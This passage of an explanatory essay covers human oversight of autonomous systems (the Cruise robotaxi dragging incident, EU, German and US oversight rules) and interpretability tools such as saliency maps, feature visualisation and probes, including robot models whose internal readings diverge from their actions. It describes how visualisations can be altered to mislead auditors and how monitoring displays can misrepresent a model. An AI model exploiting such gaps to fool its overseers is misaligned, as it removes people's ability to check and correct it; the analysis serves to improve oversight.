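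Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why the car had moved. Exponent found three errors, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software failed to detect where the woman was. It also misjudged which part of the car had hit her, treating the crash as a side impact, and responded by pulling over instead of making an emergency stop. Finally, it was wrong about the car's own position and failed to recognise that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb. A wide-angle camera on the left side had the woman's feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the final stop, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never classified or tracked her.

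Cruise also had staff who monitored its cars remotely, but they received a misleadingly short record of the accident. Luu, summarising an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that about three minutes after the crash the car sent a 14-second video that showed the collision but not the dragging. The first known message among Cruise staff about the dragging came in the early hours of the next morning. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise acknowledges that this was partly because the department believed the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident.

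A live display would not have given remote staff enough time to stop the car. At a steady 7.7 mph, the car would cover 20 feet in 1.8 seconds, or in about 3.5 seconds if it sped up and slowed down evenly. In that time, an operator would have had to open the right camera view, recognise a pair of legs at its edge and send a command over a mobile network.

The result could have been different if the car had stayed still until a person approved the move. An operator shown the left camera's view beside the software's map could have seen that the map didn't include a person whose legs were visible on camera, and would have had as much time as needed to work out what that meant. Exponent judged that a human driver would have done better than the robotaxi, and a driver who felt the impact would have had a strong reason to get out and look. In November 2023 Cruise recalled all 950 of its driverless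 cars to update the software so that they would remain stopped after a crash of this kind.

### What the rules require

The European Union's main law on AI, the AI Act, deals with human oversight in Article 14. The article applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include many of those used in hiring, border control and critical infrastructure. Their makers must design them, with suitable interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to this must be able to:

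- understand the system's capabilities and limits, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

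The article does not explicitly require that operators be able to predict what the system will do next, though nobody can detect unexpected performance without some idea of what to expect. Its wording on automation bias is also weaker than it looks, because a person can know that people trust machines too much and still do so themselves.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but according to Cooley, the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. Even then, the article won't apply directly to self-driving cars, because the Act leaves road vehicles to separate EU legislation, and it won't apply at all to purely military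 systems.

Germany has a more specific rule for remote supervision. Its Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires every driverless vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the driving system from a distance and approve manoeuvres. If the vehicle cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely, propose a way to proceed and send the supervisor the data needed to judge the proposal. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously, which avoids much of the vigilance problem. But this depends on the vehicle recognising that it needs help, and the Cruise car did not recognise that there was a person underneath it.

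The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Interfaces must be readily understandable to trained operators, give "transparent feedback on system status" and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive also requires realistic testing, and most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before deployment.

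Despite the phrase about human judgment, it is a myth that the directive requires a human in the loop whenever a weapon uses force, according to a War on the Rocks article by people who worked on the 2023 text. The directive also exempts some operator-supervised weapons from the senior approvals, including those that defend bases and crewed vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks". In such an attack, the operator would have very little time to understand what the weapon was doing.

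The 2023 wording may no longer be current. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an updated directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary raising concerns about any revision that shortened testing or limited operators' ability to use their judgment. A Senate committee has since backed legislation that is more detailed than the directive. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the proposal would require that the people controlling a weapon have adequate monitoring data and a means to intervene, and that the system record how it selected its targets.

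### Can people do the job?

Rules like these may assign people a task they cannot perform. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that research gives little reason to think people can do what such policies expect. People often fail to tell a system's good advice from its bad advice, and when they override it, they frequently make the result worse. Green also argued that requiring oversight people cannot provide does harm, because it makes a flawed system seem safe enough to use and shifts the blame for its failures onto the person overseeing it.

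The aftermath of the Tempe crash fits the second argument fairly well. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, although the NTSB had identified Uber's failings as contributing causes.

Bainbridge anticipated part of the first argument in 1983. Companies often install a computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than people can, and then ask a person to check those decisions. If the computer considers more factors than the person can, and does so more quickly, the person cannot check each decision as it happens. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 raised a similar concern about military AI, warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio,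 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Defenders of oversight can reply that these are failures of particular jobs, which designers can change. The Tempe driver had to watch a road for hours with no useful warning. An operator who has to approve a stopped car's next move has a narrower task that people can plausibly do. Green doesn't reject oversight altogether, but would require an agency that proposes to rely on human overseers to first show evidence that they can do the work, and then submit its plan to public review.

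Gathering that evidence is possible but slow. Suppose a company wants to show that an operator misses fewer than 5 percent of a system's faults, so it plants faults and counts how many the operator catches. An operator who misses 5 percent would catch *n* planted faults in a row with probability 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, which first falls below 5 percent at *n* = 59, so the operator would have to catch 59 in a row to provide reasonably strong evidence. At a realistic rate of one fault a month, the test would take almost five years. If the company planted all 59 in a week, the operator would expect them, and the company would learn little about how the operator performs in an ordinary week when nothing goes wrong.

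Airport security partly solves this problem with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags during normal shifts and tells screeners afterwards whether they caught them. The planted images help screeners stay vigilant by making threats less rare, and they let managers continuously measure how many threats each screener misses. A warehouse could do something similar by occasionally deleting a person from the map on the operator's screen while the robot kept the correct map. This would be much harder to do safely with a car on a public road, where a driver reacting to a planted fault might brake in front of real traffic.

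## Which parts of its input does a neural network respond to?

Researchers have two well-known ways to investigate whether a network such as the warehouse robot's responds to people or only to their orange safety vests. A saliency map marks the parts of a single input, such as a camera image, that most affect the network's output. Feature visualisation produces an image that strongly activates a chosen part of the network. Both methods produce pictures that are easy to misread.

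### How to make a saliency map

Suppose the robot's network outputs a braking score, *S*, and the robot brakes harder when *S* is higher. A gradient map shows, for each pixel, how much *S* would change if that pixel alone became slightly brighter. The value for pixel *i* is |∂*S*/∂*x*<sub>*i*</sub>|, where *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is the pixel's brightness. The method comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman's *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013).

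The alternative is to mask or blur a region of the image, run the network again and record how much its output *S* changes. The value for region *R* is *S*(*x*) − *S*(*x*<sub>*R*</sub>), where *x* is the original image and *x*<sub>*R*</sub> is the image with that region masked or blurred.

A simple network might compute *S* = 3*x*<sub>1</sub> + 2*x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>3</sub> + 0*x*<sub>4</sub>, where *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>4</sub> are the brightnesses of an image's four pixels, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For the brightness values below, *S* is 1.9.

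| Pixel | Brightness | Gradient | Drop in *S* with a black mask | Drop in *S* with a grey mask (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pixel 1 has the largest gradient, but blacking out pixel 2 changes the output most, because pixel 1 was already nearly black. A grey mask makes pixel 3 seem irrelevant, because it was already grey. These results are all correct, but each measures the effect of a different change. Many maps also show only the size of the effect, so pixel 3 would look moderately important, but readers couldn't tell that brightening it makes the robot brake *less*.

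In a real network, the gradient differs from image to image and accurately predicts only the effect of small changes. Masking tests larger changes but takes longer, because the network has to run once for every region. It can also miss redundant evidence. If the worker's arm and shoulder are each enough to trigger braking, the network still brakes when only one of them is covered, so neither appears to matter.

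Per-pixel gradient maps tend to be noisy, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, uses a late layer of the network, where each channel is a coarse grid of activations. It weights each channel by its average gradient, adds the channels up and keeps the positive values, which gives a blurry heatmap.

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) used blurring to study networks that play Atari video games. A grey patch can mislead because it adds edges to the image, whereas a blur mainly makes it less certain where things are. The networks give each possible action a score, and the researchers measured the effect of a blur as ½‖π(*I*) − π(*I*′)‖², half the sum of the squared differences between the scores for the original frame *I* and the blurred frame *I*′.

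The researchers also tested the saliency maps on a case where they knew the answer. They added pixels to each frame that gave away an expert player's next move, and trained some agents on these frames and others on frames where the extra pixels were random. The two groups played indistinguishably, but their maps clearly differed. The researchers then asked 31 students which of two agents had the more robust strategy. Eleven chose correctly from video alone, and 18 did so once the video included saliency maps. All the students watched the plain videos first, so part of the improvement may have come from a second viewing.

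### How feature visualisation works

A saliency map explains the response to one image, whereas feature visualisation is meant to show what a unit, meaning a single activation or channel, responds to in general. It starts with an image of random noise, *x*, and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that increases the unit's activation, *a*. Each step replaces *x* with *x* + η ∂*a*/∂*x*, where η sets the step size. For a unit that responds to safety vests, the result might be a field of orange patches with reflective stripes.

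When researchers search for an image that strongly activates a unit in the network, they usually add constraints that favour natural-looking pictures. They can also skip the search and collect the real images that activate the unit most strongly, which are known as dataset examples.

### A tool for a game-playing agent

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) combined these ideas in an interactive tool. The agent it studied played CoinRun, a game with randomly generated levels in which a character must get past buzzsaws and moving enemies to reach a coin. The agent's network received a small image of the game and output a probability for each action. It also output a value, roughly its estimate of the chance of finishing the level.

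The tool traced this value back to a layer in the middle of the network. It used integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients as the activations rise from zero to their actual levels, so the contributions sum to the total change in value. The researchers grouped the layer's channels into a few features, gave each a colour and used dataset examples to label it, for instance as "coin" or "buzzsaw obstacle". A user could step through a recorded game and see which objects raised or lowered the value.

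To find errors, the researchers looked for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the network had estimated. Once, the value jumped from 95 to 98 percent for a single time step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. Another time, it fell from 94 to 85 percent because the network mistook the agent's own crouching figure for a buzzsaw. Both errors were too brief to affect play. The tool also helped explain some of the agent's failures, which occurred in about 1 in 200 levels. In one case, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw, and the network, which had no memory, steered the agent into the hidden blade.

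The researchers tested their labels by editing the network's weights. To remove the buzzsaw feature, represented by the vector *v*, they made an edit equivalent to multiplying the activations by *I* − *vv*<sup>T</sup>/‖*v*‖², where *I* is the identity matrix. This leaves everything at right angles to *v* unchanged. Over 10,000 levels, the share that the agent failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent, and other failures did not increase. A similar edit made the agent much worse at avoiding enemies moving left.

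This is strong evidence that the network used the buzzsaw feature, but the network also used something else. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed 32.2 percent of levels because of them, so the edit caused only about 39 percent of the additional failures that complete blindness to buzzsaws would. The researchers did not edit the coin feature, so their explanation of the false coin is less well tested than their explanation of the false buzzsaw.

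Hilton and colleagues could interpret far fewer features in an agent trained on only 100 levels, and that agent finished less than two-thirds of new levels. They suggest that varied training produces features people can interpret, though they call this "highly unproven". If they are right, a robot trained in a single warehouse could be unusually hard to interpret. Ordinary feature visualisation produced only clouds of colour on CoinRun, so their tool relied on dataset examples instead.

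### Testing the pictures

A map can look convincing because it traces the objects in the image, even if it doesn't depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this by replacing the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output and working back. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should, but maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, did not. The guided backpropagation maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training.

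In the integrated gradients maps, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, although the pattern of positive and negative values soon disappeared. Someone judging by eye could have mistaken the map from a partly randomised network for one from a trained network.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this, arguing that the outcome depends on the task. It used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the correct label, and found that plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed the checks. Passing shows that a map depends on the network, but a person may still misinterpret the map.

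Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined those interpretations. They found 46 claims about game-playing agents that researchers had based on saliency maps, and only three came with further experimental evidence. They then tested three plausible stories of their own by changing the game:

- In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the map lit up around a gap in the bricks, as if the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. When the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting did not reliably follow the gap.
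- In Amidar, a maze game, the maps highlighted the displayed score, as if the agent used it as a guide. Changing the score hurt the agent's play to varying degrees, but the highlighting stayed almost the same.
- Enemies in Amidar seemed to light up as they approached the player. Measurements showed no consistent link between distance and highlighting, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect.

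The tests used small agents trained with a single algorithm, but people can make the same mistake with a network of any size. They see a bright patch on an object, recall what they would do with that object, and assume that the agent does the same.

Feature visualisation has similar problems. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations display arbitrary pictures, including the *Mona Lisa*, while its accuracy on real photographs falls by less than half a percentage point. The company that built a network could therefore deceive an auditor who relied on the visualisations.

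They also checked a standard network that nobody had tampered with. If a visualisation of "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. Through the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations from visualisations were about as different from those for photographs of the same class as the activations from photographs of unrelated classes were. The similarity increased only in the last third.

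Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, without strong assumptions about a unit, its strongest and weakest inputs are not enough to predict its response to other images. One unit might respond at 1.0 to a vest and 0.9 to any human figure, and another at 1.0 to the same vest but 0.1 to human figures. The visualisation could be identical for both, but only the first unit would help a robot avoid a worker without a vest.

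### Do the pictures work on current models?

Newer methods have not fully solved these problems. *VITAL* (2025) reports that feature visualisations of modern networks still contain repetitive patterns and irrelevant features, and become harder to interpret as networks grow. To address this, it searches for images whose activations resemble those of real images, instead of maximising one activation. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) examines saliency maps that a program optimises to produce a particular output. Without constraints, such maps could make six image classifiers report the target class from an all-black input at least 92.8 percent of the time. The program had found patterns that trigger the network, rather than the evidence in the photograph. Suitable constraints cut the rate to about 0.1 percent.

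Most recent work tests vision-language models on questions about images. The models divide an image into patches and calculate attention weights, which control how much information each step of the computation takes from each patch. An attention map displays these weights, but a sharply focused map does not necessarily mean a reliable answer. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.001 between how scattered the attention was and whether the answer was correct, across 3,090 examples and three fairly small models. The models did need the patches they attended to, since masking the top 30 percent lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points in two of the models. But they used those patches for wrong answers as well as right ones. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes cases in which a model's attention falls on the correct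 region but its text gives the wrong attribute. A robot with this problem might locate a crouching worker but classify the worker's arm as cardboard.

*AnswerMap* (2026) compares several kinds of map by greying out the eighth of the image that each map marks most strongly and counting how many of a small model's answers change. The test uses only questions about text in photographs, all of which the model had answered correctly when it saw the full image.

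| How the map chose the region | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| *AnswerMap*'s own method | 53% |
| Masking one cell at a time | 49% |
| A gradient-based method | 37% |
| Attention (best layer) | 19% |
| At random | 8% |

*AnswerMap*'s own method is to show the model one horizontal or vertical strip at a time and ask whether the strip contains the thing in question. A cell gets a high value if the model confidently answers yes for both the cell's row and its column. For an 8-by-8 grid this takes 16 runs, compared with 65 for masking, and it works on commercial models whose activations aren't public. Even so, removing the region it marked left almost half of the answers unchanged.

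Attention maps can be much more useful when developers train a model to produce good ones. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) describes a model with a component trained to find relevant regions. Masking the regions it found cut the model's accuracy from 83.8 to 36.5 percent, while masking random regions cut it only to 77.7 percent.

The evidence is weaker for robots. *Do Navigation VLA Models Ground What They Are Told?* (Sun, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that follow written directions such as "turn left at the piano", using 7,228 cases in which the directions named a visible landmark. In just 2 of 60 comparisons, the map fell on the landmark significantly more often when the model chose an acceptable action. The researchers also compared covering the landmark with a flat colour to covering a patch of the same shape elsewhere. Covering the landmark had a clearly larger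 effect in 6 of 23 configurations, although all 23 responded on average when the entire image was blanked. The maps barely predicted which landmarks would matter when covered, with a median correlation of 0.047. A null result in the covering test doesn't prove that a model ignored the landmark, because the flat patch may leave the landmark's outline visible.

### Hypotheses and the time to check them

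Defenders of these methods can accept most of this criticism. Atrey and colleagues recommend saliency maps as an exploratory tool, and Geirhos and colleagues give similar advice about feature visualisation. On this view, researchers use a picture to form a hypothesis and then test it with an intervention. Hilton and colleagues worked this way when they labelled a feature "buzzsaw" and then removed it to see whether the agent hit more buzzsaws.

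Engineers could do the same for the warehouse robot. If maps repeatedly highlight safety vests, they can hang a vest on a box, dress a mannequin in grey, and see which one makes the robot brake. Without the maps, they might not have thought to run this test. They can also look for patterns across many images rather than interpret just one. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used masking to measure how much of a robot model's behaviour depended on irrelevant parts of the scene, and found that this share predicted how the model would cope with unfamiliar conditions.

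An operator with eight seconds can't run any of these tests. If a live saliency map shows a bright patch over the worker's arm, the robot may have recognised a person, or it may be steering by the edge of something it has misclassified as a box. If the map shows only the size of the effect, not its direction, the arm might be making the robot less likely to brake. A dark patch over the arm doesn't show that the network has missed the worker, because it could be relying on the shoulder instead.

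The results from Sun and colleagues give a rough idea of how little a live map might add. In the most favourable of their 60 comparisons, the map fell on the landmark 38.9 percent of the time overall, and 4.6 percentage points more often for acceptable actions than for unacceptable ones. If 80 percent of a robot's actions are acceptable, the chance that the current action is acceptable rises only to about 82 percent when the map falls on the landmark, though an operator would probably feel much more reassured than that increase justifies.

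It would be safer to keep the maps with the engineers and give operators the findings that survive testing, for example that the robot often fails to brake for people without vests. An operator can learn that before a shift and apply it quickly. For live warnings, Mann and colleagues found a more promising signal in the model's activations. They used a probe, a small model trained to predict from activations whether an answer was correct. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present, the probe ranked a right answer above a wrong one more than 95 percent of the time in two of the three models. Their best classifier based on attention reached about 73 percent.

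## How can a network's picture of its environment be read from its activations?

Probes, like the one Mann and colleagues used to catch wrong answers, are a general method for finding out what a network represents. Unlike a saliency map, a probe detects one chosen fact from the activations, such as whether a person is in the aisle. If the probe is reliable, engineers can show its result on a screen, even when the network has no built-in list of objects.

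### How a linear probe works

Suppose engineers want to know whether the warehouse robot's steering network represents people. They record several thousand camera images and label each one according to whether a worker is in view. Then they run the network on every image, save the activations from one layer and fit a linear probe, which calculates the probability *p* that a worker is in view:

*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>)

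Here **h** is the list of activations and **w** holds one weight for each of them. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and uses σ to turn the total into a probability *p*. Fitting leaves the network's own weights unchanged and adjusts **w** and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for images with a worker and close to 0 for the others.

For a layer with two activations, fitting might produce weights of 1 and −1 and a constant of 0. If a new image gives activations of 2 and 1, the total is 1 × 2 + (−1) × 1 = 1, and the probability is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−1</sup>), or about 0.73. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of activations, but the calculation is the same and fast enough to run while the robot is moving.

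Probes became popular in language research, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes how researchers have used them to look for linguistic properties in a wide variety of models. Some researchers prefer nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks. These can find more than linear probes can, but a powerful probe may compute the answer itself from simpler information in the activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) argues that probes are more like craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, than like thermometers, to which earlier researchers had compared them.

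### Ruling out dull explanations

If 95 percent of new images show an empty aisle, a probe can be right 95 percent of the time by always answering "no". Researchers can check for this by shuffling the labels among the images, which keeps the number of each label the same. Any accuracy that remains comes from guessing the more common answer. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* uses a stricter version for language, in which every word gets a fixed random label, so a probe can succeed only by memorising. A trustworthy probe does much better on the real labels than on the random ones.

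Researchers also fit the same probe to an untrained network, whose weights are still random. Probes often beat chance even there, because the network passes on much of its input, so only the improvement over the untrained network reflects what the trained one learned. Fitting a probe directly to the pixels tests whether a fact was already easy to read from the image, in which case finding it in the activations is unsurprising.

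A probe can pass all these checks and still find information the network does not need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property with accuracy well above chance even when it was random noise irrelevant to the network's task. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers never access.

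### Changing the activations

To find out whether a network uses what a probe has found, researchers can change the activations and see what happens. The probe's weights define a direction, and the usual test moves the activations along it:

**h**′ = **h** + α**w**, where α sets the size and sign of the shift

With α = −1, the activations 2 and 1 in the example become 1 and 2, and the probe's probability falls from 0.73 to 0.27. The researchers then run the remaining layers on the altered activations. If the robot now brakes less, as it would with no worker in view, the network probably uses the information that the probe detects.

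But suppose the next layer sets the brakes according to the *sum* of the two activations. The shift leaves the sum at 3, so the robot brakes just as hard even though the probe's answer has flipped. The worker's presence is decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it, but the brakes don't depend on the direction the probe found.

Large shifts in a network's activations can disrupt it whatever their direction, so a good test also includes random shifts of the same size. It should check that the behaviour changes in the expected way, not just that it changes.

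### A board that nobody described

The best-known use of these tests involves Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million randomly generated games. Each game was recorded only as a list of squares in the order they were played, with no board, colours or rules.

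The network learned to continue these lists with legal moves, and its top choice was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because when the researchers removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a new network trained on the remaining games still made errors only 0.02 percent of the time.

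Li and colleagues then fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 percent of the squares wrong, not much better than the error of about 27 percent on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes got only 1.7 percent wrong, compared with about a quarter on an untrained network. The researchers could therefore draw the board as the network represented it, square by square.

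The researchers also edited the network's picture of the board. They altered the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The edit reduced the average number of errors, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones, from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is unusually strong evidence because disrupting the network at random would almost never produce the specific new set of moves required.

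The linear probes had failed because they were trained to label discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, and linear accuracy rose from about 75 to 99.6 percent. The network represented the board relative to that player, so a black disc was "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of activations, which can't reverse its output every turn. Engineers could make the same mistake with the warehouse robot, for example by probing for "north of the robot" in a network that represents "ahead of the robot".

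The right labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a single vector to the activations at each layer, which cut errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's colour and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc.

They also found that in the second half of the game, the network often arrived at the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became decodable. When few squares are empty, a simpler rule may be enough to predict which moves are legal. Edits to the network's internal board still worked late in the game, so the network apparently used the board alongside some other method. A display of that board would have been accurate but would not have shown everything the network used to predict moves.

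The result has held up well. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) supports it with evidence from seven families of language model, including Llama 2 and Mistral. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, edited several squares at once with almost no errors. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained each network on two games with different rules, such as ordinary Othello and a version in which trapped discs disappear. Editing one game's board with probes fitted to the other game worked almost as well as using its own probes.

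Othello is an easy case because the board has only 64 squares with three possible states each, so a short program can label every position correctly. But nobody can write out the complete state of a warehouse, and a probe finds only the facts that someone thought to label. Verbalisers, which put activations into words, are partly an attempt to avoid this limitation.

### Simulators of Atari games

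*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) applied the same approach to IRIS and DIAMOND, two networks that learn to simulate Atari games by predicting future frames. Zhang collected 10,000 frames each from Breakout and Pong and took the true positions of the ball and paddles from each game's memory.

Probes for quantities such as position output a number, and researchers usually score them with *R*², which is 1 minus the probe's squared error divided by the squared error from always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does worse than guessing the average scores below 0. These are the results of the best linear probes for Breakout:

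| Quantity | IRIS | DIAMOND | Raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | 0.85 | 0.81 | −1.31 |
| Ball, vertical position | 0.58 | 0.57 | −0.48 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score are the least informative, because a probe on the raw pixels did equally well. By contrast, probes for the ball's position scored below zero on raw pixels, on an untrained network and on shuffled labels, so the trained networks had made that position much easier to recover.

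With an *R*² of 0.85, the typical error is still 39 percent of the quantity's normal spread, since the typical error is √(1 − *R*²) times that spread. If the ball were equally likely to be anywhere in IRIS's 64-pixel-wide pictures, the probe would typically be off by about 7 pixels horizontally and 12 vertically, and a ball drawn from these readings would often be visibly in the wrong place. In Pong, which has no bricks to clutter the picture, the IRIS probe scored 0.97, for a typical error of about 3 pixels.

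Zhang also shifted IRIS's activations along the probes' directions. Larger shifts changed the network's predictions more, with correlations of about 0.97, and shifts along the paddle's direction had roughly 16 times the effect of shifts along the ball's. Zhang concludes that the network uses these representations, but the evidence is weaker than for Othello-GPT. Zhang measured how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to the new position, and reports no comparison with random directions. Larger shifts in random directions might also change the predictions more.

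### A live panel for a robot arm

OpenVLA is a vision-language-action model that turns a camera image and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to all 33 sets of activations in the model's language component during ten simulated tasks that each involved putting a black bowl on a plate. The probes predicted facts about objects, such as whether the bowl was on the plate, and about the action, such as whether the arm had grasped the bowl or should move towards the plate. Accuracy was above 90 percent for most layers.

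The researchers then built a display that shows a camera feed, refreshed about five times a second, beside a list of the decoded facts. Facts that have just become true appear in green, and those that have just become false appear in red. After the task, the user can go back through each moment with a slider. The facts also go to a rule-based program that could flag contradictions, such as a bowl that is both on the plate and inside a drawer.

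This is close to what an operator would want, but the accuracy figures are hard to interpret. Lu and colleagues discarded facts that were true less than 1 percent or more than 99 percent of the time, but did not otherwise balance the data. For a fact that is true 5 percent of the time, always answering "false" would be 95 percent accurate. They also acknowledge that the scenes barely varied, because everything except the two bowls started in the same place and the plate was always the destination. A probe could therefore do well by recognising how far the task had progressed.

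They also collected data only from successful attempts, so the probes had no examples of failure, which is when an operator most needs the panel. They ran no causal test, so the panel might list facts that had no effect on the arm.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) also found causal effects inside OpenVLA, using a different method. They identified groups of internal units associated with words such as "fast" and "slow", and held each group at a fixed level of activity. The arm moved about 28 percent further on average with the "fast" units turned up than with the "slow" ones turned up. So some concepts inside these models influence movement, but researchers have to test each one to find out whether it does.

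### Encoded but not in control

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *Encoded but Not in Control* how far a probe's reading can differ from a robot's behaviour. They tested four recent models in simulated scenes containing six objects each. The models had learned to pick up a particular object in each scene. They left the scene unchanged but rewrote the instruction to name another object that was visible and within reach. They also tested two of the models on real robots. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the arm reached for each object.

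| Setting | Model | Newly named object | Original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0 | 86.5 |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 96.5 |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5 | 98.3 |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 96.3 |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8 | 80.8 |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 94.2 |

An ordinary test would have missed the problem, because all four models succeeded in at least 98 percent of trials on simulated tasks of this type when given the original instructions.

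The instructions did affect the models. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success rate from 98 to 65 percent on these tasks and from 98 to 12 percent on another set. Naming a different object also changed the movements that the researchers decoded from intermediate layers, but not enough to redirect the arm.

Jiang and colleagues then fitted linear probes to π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The probes identified the newly named object with essentially perfect accuracy, both before and after the models' final training for these tasks. A display based on such a probe could have shown "barbecue sauce" while the arm reached for the tomato sauce.

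The perfect score is less surprising given that the researchers took the activations from the positions of the words in the instruction, which names the object. The probe shows that the network had not discarded the name, which rules out one explanation of the failure, but its result is little help in predicting what the arm would do.

Several other measurements are consistent with the model relying more on the scene than on the instruction. By one attention-based measure, the instruction contributed 26 to 28 percent of the information that π0.5 used to generate actions in the main simulated tasks, but only about 10 percent on the real robot. In one example, attention from the word for the new object stayed on the old object. After the final training, the activations grouped more by scene and less by object. Jiang and colleagues do not claim that any of this caused the failure.

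A likely reason is that when a scene in the training data always comes with the same task, a network can learn what to do from the picture alone. *LangForce* (2026) tested this by training a robot model without instructions. The model succeeded in 44.6 percent of trials across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8 percent for a model given instructions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) also finds that π0.5 contains information about the instruction that its behaviour doesn't fully reflect. The paper notes that a model's activations can change when the wording does, even if the model still relies mostly on the camera image.

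An operator would learn more from a probe that predicted which object the arm was about to grasp. To train one, engineers would need trials in which the instructed object differs from the one the arm usually grasps, each labeled with the object the arm reached for. Displaying the probe's prediction beside the instruction could warn the operator before the arm grasped the wrong object.

### From "decodable" to "used" to "believed"

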